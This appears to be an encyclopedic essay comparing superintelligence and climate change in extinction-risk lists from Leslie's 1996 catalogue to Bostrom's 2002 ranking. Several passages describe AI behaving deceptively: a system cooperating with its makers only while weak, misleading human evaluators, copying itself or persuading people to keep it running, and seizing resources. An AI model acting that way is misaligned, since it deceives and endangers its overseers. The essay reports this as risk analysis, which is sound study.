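# Superintelligence and climate change in lists of human-extinction threats, 1996 to 2026

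## What the lists rank and what the two threats are

Since the mid-1990s, philosophers, scientists and journalists have listed events that could end humanity or wreck its future, in forms ranging from book-length surveys to single tables of percentages. Most of these lists include climate change and machine superintelligence, meaning a machine intellect far beyond human ability in nearly every field. According to the Oxford Martin School's notice of the book, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a volume of essays by 25 experts, covers global warming and general artificial intelligence alongside nuclear war, terrorism, biological weapons, natural disasters, totalitarian rule, advanced nanotechnology and the collapse of society.

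People who compile lists of extinction threats disagree about where superintelligence and climate change belong. They disagree partly about the machines and the climate themselves, and partly because they use different measures and definitions. One author may rank threats by how likely they are to kill everyone, and another by how much harm they will probably do. "Climate change" can mean anything from the warming that scientists expect to the loss of the oceans.

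### Catastrophic, existential, extinct

The broadest term in use is global catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity recovers. The scale of harm required is only loosely defined. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre behind the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, said on its page for the book that an event that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, would count, but one that killed 10,000 or cost $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, would not. It saw no need to set an exact threshold between the two.

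An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the institute, introduced the term in a 2002 paper. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) classified risks by scope and severity, and defined a risk as existential if the harm would be crushing and would affect all or almost all future generations. The influenza pandemic with its 10 million dead falls far short of this definition. Bostrom notes that even the world wars and the Spanish flu barely show on a graph of world population.

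Extinction risk, the risk that no humans survive, is narrower still. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), gives several cases that count as existential catastrophes but not as extinction. In one, a totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world and most future people live badly. In another, a nuclear war or a pandemic leaves survivors at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. In a third, extreme climate change permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support, without making humans die out any sooner. This third case would put climate change on a list of existential risks but not on a list of extinction risks.

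The two narrower terms do not nest perfectly, because human extinction may not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so he does not think it would necessarily be a catastrophe if humans evolved into something else. Greaves goes further and allows that a machine takeover that left humans extinct need not be an existential catastrophe if the machines went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. On these views, artificial intelligence could leave no humans but still a future worth having, which is hardly possible on a dead planet.

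Legal usage also differs. In a part of Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) that Congress enacted in 2022, "existential risk" covers only human extinction. Permanent world tyranny, which is an existential catastrophe under the Oxford definition, is therefore at most a global catastrophic one under the statute.

### How a superintelligence could end humanity

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) shows how a superintelligence could threaten people without hating them, using the example of a system whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. He argues that high intelligence is skill in finding means and can serve almost any end, so the system's intelligence would not correct its goal. Since more computing hardware yields more decimals, the system has a reason to acquire matter and energy without limit and to remove anything that might interfere. Human beings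 are both a possible source of interference and a supply of matter. While the system is weak, cooperating with its makers may be the best way to get more decimals. Its conduct changes once it expects more decimals from a world without people, so Bostrom warns against treating earlier good behaviour as a guarantee of later safety.

Nobody would knowingly build the pi machine. More realistically, the makers would specify something close to what they want, and the system would pursue what they specified. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this fault, goal misspecification, among the ways a system can become misaligned, meaning that it acts against its makers' intentions. In one experiment cited in the report, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, without making the answers more accurate. The threat does not depend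 on consciousness, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the belief that it does as a common misconception. A system with no inner life could spread copies of itself through the internet or talk people into leaving it switched on.

But a badly chosen goal alone does not make an AI system an extinction threat. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea, which would count as misaligned but threaten no one. The argument requires a much more drastic mismatch and the power to act on it, and experts disagree about whether either will occur. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some experts find extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time. This report returns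 to these premises when it discusses Toby Ord's 2020 ranking, which depends on them.

### What "climate change" can mean on a list

All three meanings start from the same physics. Carbon dioxide and water vapour let sunlight in and trap part of the heat the ground gives off. The CO2 Newsletter (1979) traces the idea to the French physicist Fourier in 1827 and the first accurate measurements to John Tyndall in 1861. The New York Review of Books recounts that in 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius described the Earth and its atmosphere as a natural greenhouse. Adding carbon dioxide strengthens the effect. The lists differ in how far their compilers suppose the warming will go.

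The mildest meaning is expected warming, the range around scientists' central projections. Its harms, through heat, hunger, flooding and displacement, could reach the scale of a global catastrophe and still leave humanity with a future. Extreme climate change is warming well above those projections but short of a runaway, whether because emissions run higher or because the climate proves more sensitive than the central estimates assume. Greaves's planet with a permanently smaller population belongs here. A runaway greenhouse effect is something else: warming that feeds itself until the oceans evaporate, as may have happened on Venus. Nobody would survive that on Earth, so if it is possible at all it is an extinction risk in the plainest sense. (Whether human emissions could set it off is a question for the later dispute over climate change's rank.)

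An entry that reads only "climate change" doesn't show which of these outcomes the author meant. One person may call it nearly certain, meaning the warming that climate scientists expect, while another calls it very unlikely, meaning an outcome like Venus. They could still agree on all the facts. The entry may also refer to an indirect danger, since warming could make wars or state collapse more likely, and those could lead to something worse. Writers on the subject use the term "risk factor" for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. A list that counts only direct causes omits this contribution or counts it under war.

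### Four quantities

Baum (2009) starts his review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* from the usual definition of risk, which is probability multiplied by magnitude. He observes that global catastrophic risks are those of the highest magnitude, regardless of their probability. A threat can therefore be listed for its magnitude alone, so its inclusion doesn't show how likely it is. To rank the threats, the compiler has to choose among at least four quantities: the chance that the event happens, the harm if it does, the product of the two, and the chance of extinction within a stated period. These can give different rankings, as two invented threats show.

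| Quantity | Threat A | Threat B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens this century | 50% | 0.5% | A |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 million | 8 billion (everyone) | B |
| Chance multiplied by deaths | 50 million | 40 million | A |
| Chance of human extinction this century | 0 | 0.5% | B |

The third row counts only people now alive, and its ranking changes if future people are included. Bostrom argues for counting those who would otherwise have lived later. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years with a billion people on it at any time, that makes at least 10^16 lives of normal length. Half a percent of 10^16 is 50 trillion, a million times Threat A's expected toll, so Threat B then ranks first in the third row as well. The philosopher Derek Parfit had made the same point in 1984 without the arithmetic. He held that the difference between a war that kills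 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%.

This way of counting rests on a contested view in ethics, so a compiler who ranks threats by the product of chance and harm takes a side in moral philosophy, perhaps without noticing. Greaves writes that this way of counting follows naturally from the theory that the goodness of a world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. On theories based on how events affect particular people, it is much less clear that failing to bring future people into existence is a loss on this scale.

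Ranking by the chance of extinction avoids that choice but ignores everything short of the worst case. The chance that a threat causes extinction is the chance that the event happens multiplied by the chance of extinction if it does. For expected warming, the first factor is close to one because the warming is under way, so the whole argument is over the second. For superintelligence, whether anyone will build it and what it would do are both open questions. This largely explains why climate change, which people can already measure, may rank below superintelligence, which does not yet exist.

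A percentage also needs a time period before it can be ranked. A 1% chance of extinction per century is grave, but a 1% chance per year, if it held steady, would compound to about 63% over a hundred years.

### Probability without a record

Nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction from how often it has happened, as insurers do with house fires, because it has never happened. For natural hazards, the distant past gives some indirect evidence. Bostrom reasons that a species that has lived with asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years is unlikely to be wiped out by them in the next hundred. This inference needs care, because any observer will find that their species has survived so far, however lucky that survival was. Past survival gives no comparable reassurance about threats that people are introducing for the first time, such as superintelligence and a rapid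 rise in carbon dioxide from industry.

Any numbers in the lists are subjective probabilities. A subjective probability measures how strongly a person believes something will happen, given what they know. Bostrom sets a higher standard, the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on the evidence now available. He defends the use of such numbers with the example of a cave that may contain a hungry lion. If you cannot tell whether the lion is inside, the cave is unsafe for you, even if it happens to be empty. He reported in 2012 that people who had studied the matter typically put the total existential risk for the century at 10 to 20%. He added that such figures depend heavily on personal judgement and that the most reasonable figure might be much higher or lower.

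It is hard to know how far to trust such figures, because no one has a track record of predicting extinction. One can check weather and election forecasts against events. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, earned that record on short-range questions.

When an analysis gives a disaster a very small probability, most of the risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong, a point Bostrom takes from work by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the true chance is 1%. The possible mistake then contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten thousand times the figure in the analysis. Anyone who gives a runaway greenhouse effect a tiny probability based on a climate model, or dismisses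 superintelligence based on a single argument, has to allow for this kind of error.

### Before the lists

Stories about the last human being go back to the early nineteenth century. But according to *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the study of existential risk, scientists agreed on no mechanism that could kill everyone, apart from the eventual running down of the universe, until the second half of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons changed that. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which had built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and in 1947 the *Bulletin* introduced its Doomsday Clock, set at seven minutes to midnight. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned in a joint manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Environmental warnings followed. Rachel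 Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) described environmental contamination as the central problem of the age, alongside nuclear war. Paul and Anne Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted hundreds of millions of deaths from starvation. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome, used a computer model of the world to argue that growth would reach its limits within a century if trends continued.

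Beard and Torres describe these books as much more concerned with pesticides, population and resources than with carbon dioxide. In 1979 the CO2 Newsletter still presented global warming as the revival of a nineteenth-century concern. Warnings about dangerous machines also went back a long way, from an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler to the writings of the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, but they were largely separate from the movements against the bomb and against pollution.

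Isaac Asimov, a biochemist better known for his science fiction, brought all of this together in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), which Beard and Torres call the first book-length work of non-fiction on possible existential catastrophes. Asimov sorted disasters into five classes by what they would destroy: the universe, the solar system, the Earth as a home for life, the human race, and civilisation, with a few survivors. This ranks disasters by magnitude, in Baum's sense, which is almost the reverse of ranking them by urgency. According to Kirkus Reviews (1979), Asimov gave humanity billions of years before the most likely disasters of the first two classes, and thousands before a new ice age or a great melting. The review reported that thermonuclear war, in the fourth class, and the several problems of the fifth needed immediate attention.

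Both threats appear in *A Choice of Catastrophes*, but neither is prominent. According to the table of contents on Barnes & Noble's page for the book, the chapter on changing weather is in the third class of catastrophes and covers glaciers, the Arctic Ocean and variations in the Earth's orbit. Pollution appears two classes later, under the depletion of resources. Computers are the last topic of the last chapter, after population, education and technology.

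## John Leslie's catalogue of 1996

John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph, published *The End of the World* in 1996, seventeen years after Asimov's book. Leslie's book surveys what could cause human extinction and tries to judge how likely it is. Ronald Bracewell, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, set out Leslie's list in a review for Times Higher Education, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996).

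| Heading | Entries |
|---|---|
| Risks already well recognised | Nuclear, biological and chemical warfare; loss of the ozone layer; the greenhouse effect; pollution; disease |
| Risks often unrecognised: natural disasters | Volcanoes; asteroids and comets; an extreme ice age; a nearby supernova; other huge explosions in space; the unpredictable breakdown of a complex system; something unknown |
| Risks often unrecognised: man-made disasters | Unwillingness to have children; genetic engineering; nanotechnology; disasters connected with computers; failure of another vital technology; a laboratory big bang; an all-destroying phase transition; hostile extraterrestrials; something unknown |
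| Risks from philosophy | Religious threats; Schopenhauer's pessimism; negative utilitarianism; the prisoner's dilemma |

Leslie grouped the threats by how well the public already knew them. In 1996 most readers had heard of the greenhouse effect and few worried about computers, so he put the two in different groups. This does not show which he thought more probable. The second group includes both asteroid impacts, which have happened, and a laboratory big bang, which may be impossible. John J. Reilly (1998), in *The Long View*, complained that Leslie had listed the scenarios "without much attention to order or plausibility".

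The risks from philosophy are the oddest entries. Negative utilitarianism, for example, gives priority to reducing suffering, and some of its followers conclude that a world without people would be better. Leslie thought that anyone who saw no tragedy in extinction would have little reason to prevent it, though he joked that such ideas would threaten us only if anyone listened to philosophers. Today they would be called risk factors.

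### Methane and machines

A month before the book came out, Leslie (1996) summarized his reasoning in *The end is nigh*, published in Times Higher Education. He thought greenhouse warming could be fatal because it might reinforce itself. Warming land and continental shelves could release huge amounts of methane, which he described as some 30 times as powerful a warming agent as carbon dioxide, molecule for molecule. The methane would cause more warming, which would release more methane, until other factors added to the effect and temperatures shot up.

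Leslie also accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, of rejecting worst-case estimates to get the consensus it needed to sway politicians. He wrote that many climatologists saw a large chance of runaway warming if emissions did not fall. If the accusation was fair, the IPCC's reports understated the worst outcomes. But that would not show how likely those outcomes were, and Leslie gave no probability for them.

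Leslie also did not say how hot the runaway would get. He may have meant a runaway greenhouse effect in the strict sense, which nobody would survive, or extreme climate change made much worse by methane. In his article, he also listed warming with ozone loss, synthetic chemicals, vanishing habitats and dependence on a few crops as causes that might together bring about environmental collapse.

Leslie's entry for computers covers three dangers. Computers controlled nuclear weapons, to a degree that governments kept secret, they ran information systems that might break down catastrophically, and they might replace people. Leslie reported that researchers in artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century. Several thought it might be good if computers then replaced every human being, since they could be happier and longer-lived as well as smarter.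 At least one expert had announced that he was working towards this, and Leslie added that computers might soon be working towards it too.

Only the third danger involves superintelligence. Leslie was worried about people who wanted humanity gone, whereas nobody in Bostrom's example of the pi machine wants that. He thought these people were relying on bad philosophy, because it was far from clear that a computer, however smart, would be conscious or have a life worth living.

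Leslie called full-sized computers the main threat "in the near future". The remark follows a passage on grey goo, a swarm of tiny self-copying machines that he thought was probably two or three centuries away. He seems, therefore, to have been comparing computers with the other exotic dangers. He did not say computers were a greater threat than nuclear war or global warming.

Smith (1998), in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, reports that Leslie defended his view of the danger of computer breakdown by citing press forecasts about the year-2000 date fault. The most extreme forecast was that 45,000 mainframes would crash and whole societies would be paralysed. The arrival of 2000 was a rough test of the danger, and nothing like this happened.

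### The doomsday argument

Based on dangers like these, Leslie gave a "guesstimate" of a 5% chance that humanity would die out within five centuries. He then raised it to 40% because of the doomsday argument, not because of any new evidence about bombs, methane or computers. The Cambridge cosmologist Brandon Carter had devised the argument in the early 1980s, and Leslie did more than anyone to develop it.

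The argument starts from how early in human history we would be if humanity had a long future. Because population has grown so fast, roughly one in ten of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. If humanity died out soon, our place in the sequence of births would be fairly ordinary. If it went on to colonise the galaxy, we would be among the very first. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, sets out the steps with round numbers:

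1. About 60 billion people have been born so far, so someone alive today is roughly the 60 billionth human.
2. Suppose there are only two possible futures. In the short one, 200 billion people ever live. In the long one, 200 trillion do.
3. Reason as if you were a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Your chance of being number 60 billion is then one in 200 billion in the short future and one in 200 trillion in the long one. It is 1,000 times greater in the short future.
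4. Apply Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It multiplies the odds of the short future by 1,000.

Reilly repeats an example from the book that makes the last step easier to accept. You have entered a lottery and think it is 98% likely to have 1,000 entrants and 2% likely to have only ten. Your name comes up within the first three draws. This is 100 times more likely with ten entrants than with 1,000, so the odds that the lottery is small rise from 2:98 to 200:98, which raises the probability from 2% to 67%.

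### From 5% to 40%

Leslie let the doomsday argument raise the probability from 5% to 40%, which moves the odds from 1:19 to 2:3 and so multiplies them by about 12.7. At full strength, the argument would multiply them by far more. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) starts from the same 5%, compares a total of 100 billion people with one of 100 trillion, and reaches 98%.

Leslie told Smith that his estimate was not higher because he doubted that the future is already fixed. The lottery example works because the number of entrants is settled before the draw. If the world is indeterministic, meaning that present conditions do not fully determine what happens next, there may not yet be a settled number of future people to infer from anyone's birth rank.

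Leslie gave Smith an estimate of 30%, the same figure as in his book. Bracewell quotes the book as putting humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". The article and the book cover the same period, and both start from 5%. Their estimates differ because Leslie gave the doomsday argument different weight, multiplying the odds by about 12.7 in the article and about 8 in the book. He called 70% the hopeful end of the range, so the two estimates do not contradict each other, but they show how tentative they were.

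If every threat on the list would strike at about the same date, the total number of people who ever live would be about the same whichever threat killed them. Your birth rank would then count equally in favour of each threat, leaving their ranking unchanged. The following calculation uses Leslie's totals from the article, but the division of the 5% among the threats is invented.

| Cause of extinction within 500 years | Before the argument | After the argument |
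|---|---|---|
| War | 2.5% | 20% |
| Greenhouse effect | 1% | 8% |
| Computers | 0.5% | 4% |
| Everything else | 1% | 8% |
| Total | 5% | 40% |

The doomsday argument multiplies each probability by eight, so their order stays the same. Dividing the 5% differently would change the rows but not the multiplier. The argument can therefore make both superintelligence and climate change look much more dangerous without giving any reason to rank one above the other.

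Different dates would change this a little. If there have been 60 billion births so far and there are 100 million a year from now on, extinction in 100 years would mean 70 billion people in all, and extinction in 500 years would mean 110 billion. At full strength the argument favours the earlier date by a factor of 110/70, or about 1.6. If computers were the nearer danger, the argument would raise their probability relative to that of the greenhouse effect, but it would make them the more likely cause of extinction only if the two probabilities were already close.

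A larger complication is who counts as one of "us". If the machines that replaced humanity were conscious and counted as some of us, a takeover would begin a long and populous future, and the doomsday argument would make that takeover less likely. Leslie had doubts about machine consciousness, so he could treat replacement by machines as an ending like any other. Olum regards it as a flaw that the argument depends on who is counted. In one of his examples, a person in a numbered room cannot work out how a coin fell without first deciding whether chimpanzees in other rooms count as observers.

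### Why Leslie never added up the risks

Bracewell objected that Leslie had not calculated the book's 70% chance of human survival. After discussing risk assessment at length, Leslie had declined to combine the separate probabilities and only reported what he felt "inclined to say". Leslie explained that the total risk could not exceed 100%. Bracewell replied that actuaries routinely combine several risks of death, year by year, to get a life expectancy.

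Bracewell was right about the arithmetic. Leslie's reason rules out simple addition, but there are other ways to combine risks. Three independent risks of 40% add up to 120%, but the chance of escaping all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, which leaves a combined risk of 78%. The comparison with actuaries is less convincing, since they have records of deaths and Leslie had only guesses. Still, a worked total would have shown readers how much of the risk came from the greenhouse effect and how much from computers. Bracewell thought population growth was the danger to concentrate on.

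### Does the argument work?

The main objection is that the argument counts your birth rank as evidence but ignores the fact that you exist, which was more likely if there were going to be more people. In Olum's example, the long future has 1,000 times as many people as the short one, so your existence multiplies the odds of the long future by 1,000 and your birth rank divides them by 1,000. The two effects cancel, and Leslie's 5% stays at 5%. In his annotated *Preprint archive*, Bostrom says he believes the physicist Dennis Dieks had this idea first and that several others seem to have reached it independently.

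Leslie rejected the premise that anyone's chance of being born goes up with the number of humans, which offended his intuitions, according to Mark Greenberg's review in the London Review of Books, *Apocalypse Not Just Now*. He held that the only relevant question was how likely you were to find yourself in the twentieth century, given that you had been born human. Greenberg answered that Leslie could not both treat your place in the sequence of births as random and deny that a longer future gives you more chances to exist. If you could have had any place in the sequence, you might well have had one that exists only if humanity has a long future. If you could only have been born when you were, your birth rank is no evidence about how many people will follow.

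Bostrom replies to the objection with a story about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories of the universe left, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, and they are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. The philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because our existence makes the theory with more observers a trillion times likelier. Most people find this absurd, yet it follows from the premise that cancels the doomsday argument. Olum accepts the philosopher's reasoning if the two theories were about equally credible to begin with, though he allows that a theory might deserve less belief the more observers it implies. Milan Ćirković (2001), in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, finds the arguments for the premise flawed or at best inconclusive.

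The doomsday argument is still disputed thirty years after Leslie's book. Mogensen thinks it fails and writes that it persuades very few people. But Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, offers a version meant to withstand the main objection and estimates a 0.2% yearly risk of global catastrophe for the coming century, about twice the yearly rate that would produce Leslie's 40% over five centuries. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, keep a mild shift against very large future populations but say that strong evidence about the future could outweigh it.

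Leslie later made weaker claims. *Risking human extinction* (Leslie 1999) still listed runaway warming and the replacement of humans by computers, but said that humanity might well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries. In *The Risk that Humans Will Soon Be Extinct* (2010), he said that how to apply Carter's reasoning was controversial, and concluded only that humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy could not be high. Bostrom, who drew on Leslie's catalogue for his own 2002 list, rejects both the doomsday argument and the premise that cancels it.

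## Nick Bostrom's ranked list of 2002

Leslie had sorted threats by familiarity. Six years later, in *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) ranked eleven threats roughly by how likely they were to cause extinction. Superintelligence came fourth and runaway global warming came last.

### A talk in Palo Alto

The list began as a talk at a gathering for supporters of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, the construction of machines and materials atom by atom. The gathering took place in Palo Alto, California, from 20 to 22 April 2001. The institute's chairman, Eric Drexler, had two slots in the programme for "The Big Picture" on nanotechnology, and there were evening sessions on the singularity, the point at which some futurists expect machine intelligence to transform the world (Foresight Institute, 2001). Bostrom's talk was called "Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches", with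 the subtitle "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong" (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015).

Three weeks later, Bostrom (2001) announced a written version in *Existential Risks*, a message to the Extropians mailing list. The Extropians were transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The abstract in that message named two sources of danger, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. By the time the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper in 2002, Bostrom had added nuclear war to the abstract as an example of a well-known threat. Neither abstract mentions the climate. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice for Foresight's readers, Bostrom pointed out the attention he had given to destructive uses of nanotechnology and suggested that the text might become a white paper for the institute.

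Bostrom cites Drexler, Ralph Merkle, Robert Freitas and Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology, and the roboticist Hans Moravec, the novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil on the arrival of superintelligence. For what could go wrong with a superintelligence's goals, he refers readers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about making such a machine safe. Leslie's book was his main source for the catalogue as a whole, and Leslie, Freitas and Gubrud commented on the paper.

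### Endurable and terminal

Bostrom calls a risk existential if the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He separates existential risks from all others with a grid of scope (how many people a disaster affects) and intensity (how badly it affects each of them).

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risks |
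| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |

People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to live with it, while a terminal one kills its victims or cripples them for good. Bostrom counts even some severe disasters as endurable, such as a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years. He also puts moderate global warming in this group, so he excludes it before the ranking starts.

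Probability is a third dimension, and Bostrom sets no minimum for it. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk because people could not be sure of that at the time.

Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes, with names adapted from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". Three of the classes depend on his idea of posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours. Superintelligence and environmental damage each appear in more than one class.

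| Class | What happens | Superintelligence | Climate and environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Badly programmed superintelligence | Runaway global warming |
| Crunches | Human life goes on but never reaches posthumanity | A limited machine might hold humanity back | Resource depletion or ecological destruction |
| Shrieks | Posthumanity arrives in a very narrow and poor form | Flawed superintelligence takes over | None |
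| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation slowly loses what we value | Machine minds may outcompete beings who care about more than efficiency | None |

### The eleven bangs

Bostrom listed the more likely risks first within each class. All but one of the risks he classed as "bangs" have a counterpart in the version of Leslie's catalogue that Times Higher Education printed.

| Rank | Bang | Counterpart in Leslie | Bostrom's main point |
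|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Nanotechnology | Self-copying robots look easier to build than a defence against them |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | Nuclear war | Nobody can be sure that humanity would survive the aftermath |
| 3 | Shutdown of the simulation we live in | None | We may be simulated minds, and someone may switch us off |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | Computers | Its makers may give it the wrong goals |
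| 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | Biological warfare; genetic engineering | Someone may design a virus that spreads unnoticed and then kills |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("grey goo") | Nanotechnology | Engineers can guard against accidents, but an arms race may stop them |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | Something unknown | Nobody has thought of everything |
| 8 | Physics disasters | Laboratory big bang; phase transition | Experiments may have effects that current theory rules out |
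| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | Disease | Travel and cities help infections spread |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | Asteroids and comets | The risk is real but very small |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | Greenhouse effect | Warming may feed itself, as perhaps on Venus |

Bostrom says of the bangs that he has "tried to rank them roughly", and he offers the order as a basis for discussion, not as a set of firm claims. He gives no probability for any single bang, so readers cannot tell how much more likely he thinks one is than the next.

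Bostrom left supervolcanoes, supernovae, air pollution, the loss of biodiversity and a gradual fall in human fertility off the list because he thought them too unlikely to end humanity, so even the last threat on the list ranked above them. Several of these had been in Leslie's catalogue. Bostrom classed hostile extraterrestrials, also from Leslie, as a whimper. He thought that by the time we met any, our civilisation would probably be spread so widely through space that conquering it would take a long time.

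### Why superintelligence came fourth

Bostrom argues for the fourth bang in one paragraph. The makers of the first superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to destroy humanity, if its intelligence gives it the power to do so. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it puts this minor request above everything else the person wants. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

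This is an earlier version of the pi machine in Bostrom's 2012 paper, and the idea was not originally his. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a machine whose task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The entry refers readers to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* for a fuller discussion and says the idea may go back to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

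Bostrom never directly compares superintelligence with the three threats above it, but his reasons for ranking those threats so high help explain the order. Nanotechnology comes first because it seems to favour the attacker. A weapon made of tiny self-copying robots would need no rare isotopes and no large factory that inspectors could find. One malicious person might be able to release it, and rival states might race to build such weapons and then feel pressure to strike first. Nanotechnology ranks much lower in later lists, but in 2001 Bostrom was speaking to an audience that expected it to arrive.

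Bostrom ranked nuclear war second, even though he doubted that it would kill everyone directly. The arsenals already existed, and he thought a nuclear winter or the collapse of civilisation might kill the survivors.

The third bang rests on a philosophical argument. If future civilisations have vast computing power, they may run many detailed simulations of their ancestors. Simulated minds like ours could then far outnumber biological ones, in which case we are probably simulated, and whoever runs the simulation could stop it. Bostrom thought it would be dishonest to leave this risk off the list until someone had refuted the argument. Beard and Torres report that people outside the field are generally sceptical of such arguments. If a reader rejects this one, superintelligence moves up one place in the ranking.

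It is also unclear whether the fourth bang fits Bostrom's definition of a bang. CAPAS, a centre at Heidelberg University that studies apocalyptic ideas, notes that the "intelligent life" in the definition could one day include artificial intelligence. Under a literal reading, a superintelligence could then kill every human without causing a bang. Bostrom evidently meant it to count, since he writes of a machine that annihilates humankind.

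But he also lists flawed superintelligence, in which a badly programmed machine takes over and carries out its faulty goals, as a shriek. He doesn't explain how to tell which cases are bangs and which are shrieks. Another shriek is a repressive world regime, which a small group might set up by controlling the first superintelligence. Bostrom thinks the shrieks have a substantial probability, so fourth place among the bangs understates how much of the total risk he connects with superintelligence.

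Bostrom listed superintelligence as a threat, but he did not want to delay it. He argued for speeding up technologies that protect against the dangers of other technologies, and he counted superintelligence among them. He thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later. If it came before advanced nanotechnology, it could help to build defences against nanotechnology and shorten the period in which nobody had any. If nanotechnology came first, it would do little to make superintelligence safer, except perhaps by making it easier to copy human minds into computers.

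### Why global warming came last

Bostrom gives runaway warming three sentences. He suggests that the release of greenhouse gases might start a strongly self-reinforcing process, and adds that this may be what happened on Venus, where the temperature is about 450 °C. He hopes that people will have the technology to counteract the trend before it becomes truly dangerous.

Climate change ranks last largely because Bostrom lists only its most extreme outcome. He leaves out moderate warming because it is endurable, and he has no entry for climate change that is extreme but less severe than the outcome he lists. That outcome is ranked against threats that he defines much more broadly.

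Bostrom applies a looser standard to nuclear war than to extreme warming. For nuclear war, he says it is enough that we cannot be sure humanity would survive, and he counts indirect routes to extinction through a damaged climate and the collapse of civilisation. Someone could make the same argument about extreme warming, which might also wreck harvests and bring down states. Bostrom never considers these routes, however likely or unlikely they are. Including them would have made the warming entry cover more outcomes, which could only have raised its probability.

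Bostrom ranks runaway warming below asteroid impact. He says that an object at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or one chance in 5,000 per century. He thinks it would probably take a larger object to kill everyone, so the chance of extinction is smaller still. Taken at face value, the order implies a risk from runaway warming of less than 0.02% per century, though Bostrom does not claim that much precision.

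Bostrom ranks warming below asteroids, which is odd because humanity's long survival gives some reassurance about asteroids but none about industrial greenhouse gases. He probably ranks warming lower because he hopes for a technical remedy. Warming takes time, and he expects technology to advance quickly.

The same expectation of rapid technological progress raises the threats at the top of the list. Rapid progress would soon bring nanotechnology and superintelligence, along with the means of cooling the planet, while slow progress would delay them, and people may have to face a warming world without better tools. The rankings of superintelligence and climate change therefore depend partly on the same forecast. Bostrom comes close to saying so when he writes that a substantial slowdown in technology and the economy would call for a closer look at the crunches.

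Environmental damage heads the list of crunches, together with resource depletion. In this scenario, some other cataclysm destroys modern technology, and the survivors then find that their ancestors have used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, or that natural conditions have become less favourable. Environmental damage does not start the disaster, so it would now be called a risk factor. Bostrom thinks crunches are much less likely than bangs and says they should not dominate our thinking. He takes shrieks more seriously than crunches, and superintelligence also appears among the shrieks, so adding up the classes would widen the gap between the two threats.

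### At least 25%

Bostrom gives a probability only for existential disaster as a whole. He writes that putting it below 25% would be misguided and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. He adds that even a 1% probability would justify serious attention because so much is at stake.

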